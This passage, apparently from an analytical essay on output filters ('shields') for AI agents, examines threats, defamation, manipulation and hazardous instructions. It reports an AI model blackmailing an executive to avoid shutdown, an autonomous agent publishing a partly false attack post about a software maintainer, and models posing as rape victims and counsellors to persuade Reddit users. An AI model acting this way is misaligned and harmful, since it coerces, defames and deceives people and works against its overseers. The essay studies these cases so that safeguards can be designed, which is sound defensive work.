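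A perfect score on one scenario is weak evidence about others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed after training on similar scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. For *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow three versions of a written constitution. On the same family of tests, two of the resulting models took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original, and the third did so about as often. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models from several companies did other kinds of harm in other simulations, such as helping a user commit fraud. A shield therefore still can't rely on the agent behaving well.

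### The same call with a harmless body

As a tool call, the blackmail email has the form send_message(executive, internal email, body). Nothing in this record is unusual, because the agent has permission to use the tool and is emailing one colleague through an internal channel.

Now suppose the agent had sent the executive this email at the same moment:

> I saw that you plan to shut me down at 5pm. Three customer orders are still open. Could you wait until somebody takes them over?

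In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail 84% of the time even when its replacement shared its values. KTVU's *AI system resorts to blackmail when developers try to replace it* reports that it also emailed pleas to key decision-makers. An agent may have read the same inbox before writing either kind of email, so the record of its earlier calls doesn't distinguish a plea from a threat. The letter is therefore mixed, and a content-blind shield must either block the plea or allow the threat.

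An office could forbid the agent to send unrequested messages. That rule is still content-blind, and it would stop both emails. The office would lose the plea and any unrequested warning about an overdue invoice, which it may find acceptable. But if the executive asks for a list of unfinished work before the shutdown, the agent has to be able to answer him, and its answer can contain the list or the threat.

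### What people do with words

A shield for threats therefore has to read the body, but the words alone don't determine whether it contains a threat. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished the meaning of a sentence from its force, which is the speech act a speaker performs in uttering it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future." A speaker can use that sentence to predict, order or threaten, and a listener who understands every word may still wonder which it is.

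John Searle, who developed Austin's theory, put threats in the same class as promises, since in both the speaker appears committed to a future action. A promise is to do something for the listener and a threat is to do something to the listener. Christensen (2019), in *Indirect threats as an illegal speech act*, revises Searle's account and gives these conditions for a threat:

- The speaker refers to a future act or event.
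- The listener believes that the speaker can bring it about, and the speaker believes that the listener doesn't want it.
- The speaker intends to carry it out, or at least to make the listener believe so.
- The utterance counts as an attempt to intimidate the listener.

The first condition concerns what the sentence says, while the others concern beliefs, wishes and purposes, for which the text is at most evidence. A bluff can still be a threat, so the blackmail email would be a threat even if the agent had no way to reach the executive's wife, as long as the executive believed it did.

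Speakers can also perform one speech act by performing another. "Can you reach the salt?" is literally a question about the listener's ability, but at a dinner table it is a request, because a request only makes sense if the listener is able to carry it out. Threats can work the same way. "I still have the photographs" conveys only that the speaker is able to do something. It mentions no future act or harm, but a listener who fears the photographs will infer both.

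In *Is that a threat?*, Schiller calls a threat covert when the speaker only insinuates the threatened action, which leaves the speaker room to deny having made a threat. Schiller thinks covert threats are probably much more common than open ones. Schiller also holds that no English sentence is a threat by default. Even "If you come any closer, I'm going to zap you" may come from someone whose sweater is full of static electricity.

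Two invented emails to the executive show the same thing in an office. The first concerns a contract:

> The supplier contract is ready for your signature. If you go ahead at five, the board will receive the full file tonight. They asked for it before Thursday's meeting.

The second concerns the shutdown:

> I have read your messages to her, and your wife has not. If you go ahead at five, the board will receive the full file tonight. You still have time to cancel the shutdown.

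The executive receives the same middle sentence in both emails, but it is a notice of a routine delivery in the first and a threat against him in the second. A reader of the whole body can tell the emails apart by the neighbouring sentences. If the middle sentence were the entire email, the text-only argument would apply, and the shield would also need information about what happened that day.

### How American courts identify a threat

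In August 1966, an 18-year-old named Watts said during a discussion at a rally in Washington that he would not report for the army. If the army ever made him carry a rifle, he said, "the first man I want to get in my sights is L. B. J.", meaning President Lyndon B. Johnson. A jury convicted him of threatening the president. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal. It held that the remark was "political hyperbole" and not a true threat, the legal term for a threat that the Constitution's guarantee of free speech doesn't protect.

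The U.S. Supreme Court relied on the political setting, the conditional form of the remark and the listeners' reaction. Watts had vowed never to enter the army, so his condition would never be met, and according to his lawyer both he and the crowd had laughed. In the blackmail email, however, the condition gives the agent leverage, because the executive can meet it by cancelling the shutdown before five o'clock. The word "if" is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a message is a threat. A shield cannot use laughter as evidence either, because it has to decide before anybody has read the message.

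*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) added a requirement about the speaker's state of mind. Billy Raymond Counterman had been sentenced to four and a half years for stalking, based on Facebook messages he sent to a woman named Whalen. Of the messages NTD quotes, "Die. Don't need you" is hostile on its face, but "Was that you in the white Jeep?" is something friends ask each other. A woman who gets that question from an unwelcome stranger can infer that he may be watching her.

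The Colorado courts had asked whether a reasonable person would regard the messages as threats. The Supreme Court rejected that test by seven votes to two, Howe reports in *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute*. Prosecutors must show that the defendant had "some subjective understanding of the threatening nature of his statements", according to the opinion as quoted in the Harvard Law Review. Recklessness is enough, so they need only prove that the defendant knew others could take the words as threats and sent them anyway.

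Applying this requirement to a language agent raises the question of whether a model has a state of mind at all. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI sets that question aside and argues that goals and incentives best explain the behaviour. In one run, GPT-4.5 wrote in its reasoning that its best move was to use the executive's personal situation as leverage, and then drafted the extortion email. A shield that receives only the tool call has no access to that reasoning.

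But an office doesn't have to copy the American rule. According to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, the Court required a culpable state of mind so that fear of prosecution would not deter people from lawful speech. Blocking an agent's email punishes nobody and does far less harm than a prison sentence. The shield could instead test whether a message is fit to provoke serious fear, a phrase that Christensen translates from the Danish Penal Code. (Danish prosecutors must still prove intent.) With this test, the shield wouldn't have to determine the agent's purposes, but it would still need information about the recipient's situation.

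Watts and Counterman were both accused of threatening violence, whereas the agent in Anthropic's test threatened exposure. This makes blackmail harder to recognise from its parts, because telling a board about an executive's conduct and asking for a postponement can each be legitimate. The harm comes from making the disclosure depend on whether the postponement is granted.

### What a list of phrases would catch

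Many threats are explicit and follow recognisable forms, so a filter could look for those forms without settling the philosophical questions. Christensen says direct threats often name the victim, the harm and the threatener, as in "We will kill all of you". Checking text against a list of such phrases takes little compute and would always catch that sentence. It would rarely block legitimate messages, since an office assistant has little reason to write these words except when relaying someone else's threat. The filter would wrongly flag Watts's remark, but few assistants discuss the president in those terms.

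The blackmail email contains no violent word. To catch it, the list would have to include a pattern such as "if you … will receive" or the phrase "remains confidential". But the pattern also matches "If you approve the order today, the customer will receive it on Friday", and the phrase is common in letters from personnel departments. The form "if you do this, I will do that" is as common in offers as in threats, and the two differ in whether the listener wants what follows.

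The same pattern would also miss most threats. Only about a quarter of 470 written threats from American cases were conditional, and a second study of 301 threats found a similar share. In a collection of 51, the share was 37%. Christensen examined 68 written messages from 22 cases in the higher Danish courts and found that most of the threats were indirect. Disputed wording may be one reason a case reaches a higher court, so indirect threats could well be less common among threats in general. Still, no plausible list of threatening phrases would contain "Was that you in the white Jeep?" or "I still have the photographs".

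Word patterns work better when the person writing them knows what the messages might contain. To score the blackmail runs, Anthropic's researchers used one check that verified the email address and searched for particular threatening words. They had written the scenario, so they knew whom the model might threaten and with what. An office that installs a shield doesn't know in advance which secrets will appear in whose email.

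A human reader can often tell a threat from a warning when a list of phrases can't. Christensen finds that even indirect threats are often straightforward to identify, and disagrees with the linguist Bruce Fraser, who called it virtually impossible to determine with certainty when somebody has made a threat. In one example, the sender of an email begins "If this is how you treat honest dissent then WATCH OUT" and adds that the readers will reap what they sow. The sender could claim to be giving a warning, but somebody who gives a genuine warning neither controls the danger nor wishes for it, and this sender presents the danger as what the readers deserve. A filter that listed "watch out" would stop both this email and a warning about ice on the office steps. Christensen separates the two by asking what the sender wants and can bring about, but concedes that the answer is sometimes unclear.

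## Defamation and the blog post an agent wrote about a software maintainer

The executive in Anthropic's test had reason to fear the blackmail email whether or not its claims about him were true. Defamation, by contrast, depends on whether a claim is true, so the same damaging sentence about a person can be a useful warning or a serious wrong. In February 2026, a language agent published a post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code. The post mixed true statements, false ones and opinions.

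### A refused contribution

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. He told the story in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Coding agents had been sending the project many poor contributions, so its policy required a human who understood the change to take responsibility for any new code.

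In a follow-up post, Shambaugh explains that he had found a way to speed up some operations and had measured the gain. Making the change himself would have taken less time than writing up the task, but he wanted to give newcomers an easy first job. Willison (2026) notes that the task was labeled "Good first issue".

On 10 February, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted the change. It ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to work on their computers and the internet with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was meant for human contributors.

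*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's website, lists what it did next. The agent looked up Shambaugh's profile, searched his past contributions, wrote a post of about 1,100 words about him, published it on the same website, and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. This second post accused him by name of prejudice and insecurity. An apology dated the same day called this response "personal and unfair", but the post about him stayed online.

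None of these tool calls would have looked unusual to a content-blind shield. The day before, the agent had used the same website to publish *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a harmless post about lessons from the same request. The apology appeared there too, so "publish a post on the agent's website" is a mixed letter. The agent's earlier calls give a better clue, since it looked up a person shortly before publishing. A rule against publishing after such a look-up would have stopped the attack, but it would also block the apology and a release note thanking a contributor whose name the agent had checked.

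### The operator and the agent's instructions

Six days after the attack, the person who ran the agent came forward anonymously. According to the operator's statement, which Shambaugh published on The Shamblog, the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. (One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the denials on either side of it suggest that the operator left out a "not".)

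The instruction file that set the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech and not stand down when it was right. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of these lines were added. The file explicitly prohibited only being "an asshole" and leaking private information. Applying these prohibitions takes semantic judgment, which the operator left to the agent. The operator also ran the agent on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not the people the agent wrote about.

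Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was only pretending to be an agent. In an earlier post on The Shamblog, he used GitHub's activity data to show that the attack came 8 hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity that ran day and night. But the operator's story cannot be verified, and Shambaugh had no activity logs from outside GitHub. A shield would have had the same tool call and text to evaluate in all three cases.

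### True, false and opinion in one post

Shambaugh complained that the post "presented hallucinated details as truth". Checking each of its claims requires the project's records, and even with those records, some claims are hard to classify.

The agent correctly wrote that the project had closed its request and that the code's quality was not the reason. The post's clearest false statement of fact is that Shambaugh "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". He was applying the project's policy to a task that the project had set aside for newcomers. The agent gave this reason for the refusal in its apology, which is preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*.

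Other claims are true but misleading. The agent wrote that the request was closed "Not because it broke anything." That is true of the reason for closing it, but a reader would probably also conclude that the code had never broken anything. In fact, the agent's first version replaced 52 function calls across 20 files and failed the project's automated build almost immediately. The agent then limited the change to three places where it was safe.

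The agent also complained that the project had merged Shambaugh's 25% speed-up and closed its own 36% one. According to the agent's pull request, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, the 36% came from measurements in the task description, which Shambaugh had written. Those measurements covered two cases, and the gain in the other was 24%, slightly less than Shambaugh's. The maintainers later decided that the improvement depended too much on the machine to be worth making.

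Words such as "prejudice" and "little fiefdom" express opinions, but a court might treat the post's account of Shambaugh's motives either as opinion or as a factual claim about his state of mind. The account begins with "Here's what I think actually happened", which signals a guess, but then states flatly that the agent's code "threatened him" and quotes an anxious thought that it attributes to him. The evidence is against this account, since Shambaugh had found the speed-up himself and offered it to any newcomer who wanted the task.

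The agent also wrote that the maintainer "hid comments from other bots on the issue". This is a statement of fact, but its wording doesn't show whether it is true. To find out, someone would have to check the issue's history on GitHub.

### The elements of defamation

Shambaugh calls the post defamatory, which is his own description and not a court's finding. In law, defamation is roughly a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, communicated to at least one other person, with fault and harm. The details vary by state, and Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, an opinion of the Delaware Superior Court, sets out the versions used in Delaware and Tennessee. A shield would have to look for the elements in different places:

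- Publication means that the statement reaches someone other than the person it concerns. One reader is enough, so an email to a single colleague can qualify. The recipient field often settles this element without anyone reading the text.
- Identification means that the statement refers to the person who complains of it. A name isn't necessary. The agent's apology mentions only "a Matplotlib maintainer", but anyone who had seen the closed request could tell who that was.
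- Defamatory meaning and harm depend on how readers would understand the statement and what it does to the person.
- Fault concerns what the speaker knew or should have checked. In Tennessee, negligence about the truth can be enough. A public figure anywhere in the United States must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
- Falsity depends on what actually happened.

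A false statement doesn't always damage anyone. The news site Ars Technica covered the attack on Shambaugh in an article with quotations he never wrote, and later admitted that an AI tool had made them up. In one of them, he supposedly warned that agents can publish personalised stories about people at scale. That is a false statement of fact about a named person, but it attributes to him a sensible opinion close to his own. A shield that blocked every falsehood about a person would therefore be stricter than defamation law.

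A shield could ignore fault, just as it could ignore the purposes behind a threat. But it has to check whether a statement is false, because otherwise it would block every damaging statement about a person, including a true warning that a contractor has lost his licence.

### Why the wording cannot settle the truth

In August 2026, an Alabama jury awarded $9.25 million to a college basketball player after The New York Times incorrectly reported that he was at the scene of a fatal shooting, according to The Game Nashville's *Jury rules N.Y. Times defamed Bama hoops player* (2026). Such a report need not contain an insult or an accusation, and the same sentence would have been accurate about someone who was there. The verdict depended on where the player had been that night.

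An invented email makes the same point for an office agent. The agent writes to a clinic that is about to hire a doctor:

> Dr Meyer lost her licence in March.

If this is true, the clinic needs to know before it hires her, but if it is false, she could lose the job because of the email. The shield can receive identical input in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Even a perfect understanding of the sentence doesn't help, because its meaning is the same whether or not it is true.

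This obstacle differs from the undecidability of truth in arithmetic, since a medical board can say at once whether Dr Meyer has a licence. The shield needs access to the board's register, and the register needs to be accurate. If she got her licence back yesterday and the register is a week old, an email saying she has no licence passes the check even though it is false. A lookup also works only for facts that some register holds, and no register records who felt insecure about an AI agent's code.

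An office could instead let the agent send a damaging claim about a person only if it attaches a document that supports the claim. A program can check that the document exists, which would catch some errors. Robert Starbuck, the plaintiff in the Delaware case, alleges that Google's AI tools invented the sources for their claims about him. Checking that the document supports the claim requires reading it, and the document may itself be wrong. Before the Alabama verdict, an agent that repeated the report about the basketball player could have attached a New York Times article.

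The rule also blocks true warnings for which no document exists yet. An employee who reports harassment by a colleague may be the only source, so an agent that passes the complaint to the personnel department would have nothing else to attach.

### How courts have approached AI-generated statements

Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI tools. According to his complaint, the statements included claims that he had been convicted of assault, had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and had shot a man in the leg. He says all of this was made up, and Google doesn't contend that the statements are true. For the purposes of its motion to dismiss, Google also assumed that an AI output can be defamatory.

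In July 2026, Adams denied that motion. At this stage, a Delaware judge must accept a plaintiff's factual allegations and ask only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, so the ruling does not establish that the statements were false. Adams left the truth of the allegations to be resolved after discovery, when the parties obtain documents and question witnesses.

Google relied on an earlier case, Walters v. OpenAI, whose outcome depended on how a reader would understand a statement. According to Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age*, ChatGPT had told a journalist, Fred Riehl, that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation. Walters was not a party to that lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

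A Georgia court rejected Walters's claim in May 2025, even though ChatGPT's statement was false. As Google describes the decision, the court asked whether the context would have misled a reasonable reader and whether Riehl had believed the statement. The evidence about how Riehl received the answer, including ChatGPT's warnings to users, did not support the claim that a reasonable reader could have believed it.

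Adams declined to apply this reasoning to Starbuck's case before the parties had gathered evidence. Delaware law requires only that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, not that the reader believed it. Google's warnings might still matter, but the court had no evidence about what they said or which users had seen them. A shield that followed the Georgia approach would need information about what appeared around the text and what the recipient already believed.

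Attaching a warning to everything an agent writes may not prevent harm, though the Walters decision might suggest this simple, content-blind measure. In the MJ Rathbun case, the post openly presented its author as an AI agent, but Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its blog. His estimate is informal, and accepting the agent's argument is not the same as believing each of its factual claims. But it suggests that readers who know an AI wrote something may still be persuaded by it.

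Asking the AI whether its own statement is true doesn't solve the problem either, because the answer is more generated text that somebody has to check against other evidence. Starbuck's complaint relies partly on an answer from Google's AI, according to which it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could hardly treat the tool as unreliable everywhere else and trust it here. Adams held only that the answer might be accurate. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes another answer, from Gemini, that refers to its "dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about Starbuck.

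Another case involves a University of Tennessee coach. Satterfield's *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* describes it as a defamation case that tests AI-generated content.

### Barring the agent from naming people

An office could avoid having to judge whether its agent's claims are true by forbidding the agent to name private individuals. A program can search a text for names, though it will miss some and mistake other words for names. The rule would have stopped the post about Shambaugh, whose full name is in the title. It would also stop many false accusations against ordinary people.

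The rule would also prevent much of the agent's ordinary work. A coding agent could not credit the person who reported a bug or tell one maintainer that another had already approved a change. An office agent could not write "Ms Okafor will call you on Tuesday", send minutes that list who attended, or introduce a customer to the colleague taking over the account. Many of the 996 harmless messages in the invented office would presumably name somebody. If the office made an exception for harmless mentions, the shield would again have to decide which mentions are harmless.

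Even the strict rule would leave gaps. "The maintainer who closed request 31132" identifies Shambaugh without naming him. False statements can also harm companies, and Lambert's examples include a suit by Wolf River Electric. The rule would not protect public figures, and the parties in Starbuck's case agree, for the purposes of the motion, that he is one. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as private. Shambaugh is a volunteer whom most people had never heard of, but he helps run software that millions of people use.

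A milder rule would let the agent use names in emails and forbid them only in public posts. This would allow most of the office's email and would still have stopped the attack on Shambaugh. But the agent could still falsely tell an employer by email that a job applicant had stolen from her last company. She could lose the job even if nobody else read the email, and defamation law counts a statement as published once one person other than its subject has read it.

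## Manipulation and the Zurich experiment with AI comments on Reddit

The blog post about Shambaugh presented its author as an AI agent. By contrast, between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers with links to the University of Zurich had language models post comments in r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, without telling its users or moderators. Some comments included invented life stories, but a person could have honestly posted the same arguments.

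### The experiment and its figures

People on r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose view has shifted awards the commenter a mark called a delta. The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three conditions, to which they assigned posts at random:

- In the generic condition, the models received only the post's title and text.
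- In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- In the community-aligned condition, a model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas wrote the reply.

For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model picked a winner through a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes.

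Personalised comments won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters. The 95% confidence intervals for the personalised and generic comments overlap almost completely, so the draft contains no good evidence that profiling the posters helped.

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded posts that were later deleted. If posters were more likely to delete threads that had gone badly, the remaining threads would make the models look more persuasive than they were. Posters also award deltas out of courtesy as well as to show that they have changed their minds. People on this forum have asked for counterarguments, so the results may not apply to people who haven't.

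News reports give larger totals. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than 1,700 comments, and The Decoder gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. Neither the draft nor the moderators' statement contains these totals. The draft counts posts, and the accounts may have commented more than once in a thread.

### Invented identities and the dispute that followed

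The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment in late April 2025. Their statement, preserved in the AI Incident Database as *META* (2025), lists some of the identities the models assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. In a comment that 404 Media quotes, an account claimed, "I work at a domestic violence shelter, and I've seen firsthand" how a certain narrative hurts vulnerable people.

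The researchers told the moderators that they had read every comment to make sure it was not harmful. So a person who understood each comment, and knew that no rape victim had written it, had already approved it. The reviewers evidently did not consider false testimony harmful.

The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators wrote that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They objected to the profiling and to experiments on people who had not consented. They also complained that the university's ethics commission had authorised "values based arguments" and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said that the study was too important to forgo and that disclosure would have made it unfeasible.

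The ethics commission first replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It thought the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Within days, the university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* also reports that the commission had advised them beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that its advice was not binding. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university maintains that the lead researcher left before the study began and that the researchers are responsible. They later issued a fuller apology.

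### What made the comments objectionable

A content-blind shield could have stopped all of these comments. The forum bans undisclosed AI content regardless of what it says, so the shield would only need to check which forum the comment is for and whether it is labelled as AI content. But on a forum without such a ban, "reply to a post" is a mixed letter, and a shield has to consider who is speaking, what the comment conceals and how the writer tailored it to its reader.

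The sentence about the domestic violence shelter is useful testimony when it comes from somebody who works at one. An agent has no job or childhood, so a shield can treat every claim of personal experience like this as false when the agent speaks for itself. Finding these claims requires reading the text but not checking facts. The rule fails when an agent drafts messages for a person, since "I worked in a hospital for ten years" may be true of the manager signing the email.

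The text of a comment may not show that it was tailored to its reader. A model that has learned a poster's age and politics can pick the argument out of 16 that suits the poster best, but a person without that profile could write the same argument by chance. The agent's earlier calls would reveal the profiling, but a rule against replying after looking somebody up would also block harmless replies, as in the Shambaugh case. Tailoring a message to its reader is also not wrong in itself, since good teachers do it all the time.

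### Two definitions of manipulation

Some definitions of manipulation are based on the means of influence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that process by deceiving them.

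In a 1996 article, the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulation by the influencer's aim: a manipulator tries to move somebody away from what the manipulator sees as the ideals for belief, desire and emotion. Under this definition, it is manipulation to try to make somebody believe something you think is false, but not to try to make them afraid of something you sincerely think is dangerous.

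Both definitions classify the comment from the fake rape victim as manipulative. The reader weighs testimony that is not real, and the writer wants the reader to believe something the writer knows to be false. The definitions give different results for less blatant messages. The draft paper illustrates the forum with a thread about paying teachers more in hard-to-staff subjects, in which one commenter argues that this breeds resentment among colleagues. Suppose two people post this argument and the resentment is real. The first thinks it is a decisive reason against the plan. The second thinks the plan is excellent, but takes money to turn readers against it. Neither comment is manipulative under the definition based on means, because readers get a true reason that they can examine. The second comment is still manipulative under the definition based on aims, because its writer is trying to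 lead readers to a conclusion the writer thinks is wrong.

Conversely, a message can fare worse on Sunstein's definition than on Noggle's. An email that describes a lung cancer patient's last night in gruesome detail may frighten a smoker into quitting before she has thought about it. That counts against the email on Sunstein's definition, but it is acceptable on Noggle's if the sender believes that the smoker's fear matches the danger.

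The information a shield needs therefore depends on how its designers define manipulation. It needs the text, the facts and some idea of how the reader will take the message if the definition concerns the means, and the purpose behind the message if it concerns the aim. Whether a model has purposes of its own is as unclear here as it was for threats, but operators sometimes write their purpose in the agent's instructions, which a shield can receive. The Zurich models argued against whatever a poster believed, presumably including some views that the researchers shared.

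### Measured effects and inaccurate claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Before and after the conversation, they rated how much they agreed with a statement, from 0 to 100. In the average condition, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation. The estimated effect for the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt was 15.9 points. Among people who talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Personalisation added less than half a point, which fits the Zurich result.

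The most effective of eight prompts told the model to supply facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only asked the model to be as persuasive as possible. It also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. With this prompt, 62% of claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the most persuasive combinations, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

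The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They suspect that inaccuracy is a by-product of packing in many claims. A shield that checked facts would not catch a paid campaigner who selects true ones, but it would still be useful, particularly when the belief being promoted is false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, and that prompting them to provide only accurate information made them much less successful at raising it.

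### Influence that builds up over a conversation

A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, according to the accepted manuscript of the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. A conversation with the same model moved people 41% more. Checking one message at a time can miss the conversation's extra effect. For example, a shield that blocks any message that would shift its reader by more than 3 points would allow an agent to send six messages that each shift the reader by 2 points. If the effects add up, the reader moves 12 points.

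To prevent this, the shield's state has to include a running total, much as the shield for the water tank tracks the water level. With a limit of 10 points and steps of one point, eleven safe states and one violated state are enough. This automaton is easy to build, but the shield also has to assign each message a letter for how far it will move this reader, given everything the reader has already been told. Unlike the water level, that movement can't be read from a gauge. When harmless pieces of text combine into harmful instructions, a judge can inspect the combined text, but it can't inspect the total change in a reader's mind.

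Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict the change in belief at each turn. They used it to select the reply with the highest predicted persuasive effect from at least 12 candidates, which added 2.3 points to the effect of two open models. An engineer could instead use such a predictor to block replies once the predicted total change got too high. But the predictions could be wrong, and a large change in belief isn't necessarily a sign of manipulation. An agent that corrects a customer's dangerous misunderstanding about a medicine may also produce a very large change. A rule against manipulation would therefore need a state that records how the agent changed the reader's belief, as well as by how much.

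The state would also have to track a reader's exposure across accounts. The moderators listed 13 accounts from the Zurich experiment, and Reddit had already removed others. A shield that kept a separate total for each account would underestimate the effect on anyone who had read comments from several of them.

A limit on length and speed is much easier to compute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that models moved people 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. Limiting the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and reduced the persuasive effect by 4.2 points. The restricted models tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A content-blind shield could impose the same limit, but it would also shorten honest explanations, and most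 of the persuasive effect would remain.

The theorem about idealised recipients doesn't cover real people, so how much influence accumulates over longer periods has to be measured. The best direct evidence suggests that it may be little. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment with 3,160 participants, some of whom were given a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. The chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, so an agent that can start conversations itself might have more effect. The effects of single conversations also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again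 five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Labels for messages written by an AI

A shield can enforce disclosure without judging meaning, by adding "An AI wrote this message" to everything the agent sends. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI. On r/changemyview, such a label would have helped keep users from believing that an AI account had survived a rape, and those who wanted to debate only with people could have ignored the account.

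The label does much less about the persuasive force of an argument. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with the same persuasive chatbot under different disclosures:

| Disclosure | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Label identifying an AI | 13.1 |
| Label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

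At least 98% of the participants in every group realised they were talking to a chatbot, so the label gave them almost no new information. A label could matter more on a forum where readers assume they are talking to people, but evidence from written messages suggests otherwise. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labels naming an AI or a human expert as the author did not change how persuasive the messages were, even though most participants believed the labels.

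Disclosing the aim worked better, and a program can partly automate that too. The card that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed participants quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. A shield could copy an agent's instructions into a similar label, but this depends on the operator having written the instructions honestly. In a prompt for profiling users, which 404 Media published, the Zurich researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. An agent can also pursue an aim that its instructions don't contain. Nobody had instructed the agent in Anthropic's test to blackmail the executive, so a label quoting its instructions would not have mentioned blackmail.

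## Hazardous instructions and written rules for dangerous knowledge

A correct recipe for a poison works regardless of who wrote it or why. This makes hazardous instructions the most favourable case for a shield that sorts messages by their text. Whether a message is a threat, a defamatory claim or a manipulation, by contrast, depends on facts about the speaker, the reader or the world that the text may not contain.

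Anthropic has tried to write down which texts about dangerous substances its models must not produce. Its Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to apply a list of written rules, called a constitution, to users' questions and the model's answers. (Anthropic also uses the word "constitution" for a separate document about Claude's values.)

### Forbidden and permitted categories

The rules are categories written in plain language (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). In the paper's example for chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The harmless ones include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals.

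Sharma and colleagues consider the harmless categories essential for limiting wrongful refusals. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes another classifier with a written constitution, explains that a topic such as violence or cyber abuse includes both harmful and legitimate texts, so a list of topics doesn't determine the boundary between them. In a shield's terms, each topic is a mixed letter. HaloGuard's rules therefore also name contexts to allow, such as journalism, victim support and compliance review.

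Sharma and colleagues turn the rules into a classifier in four steps:

1. A language model trained only to be helpful writes questions that cover the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. A second model removes any refusals that slipped in.
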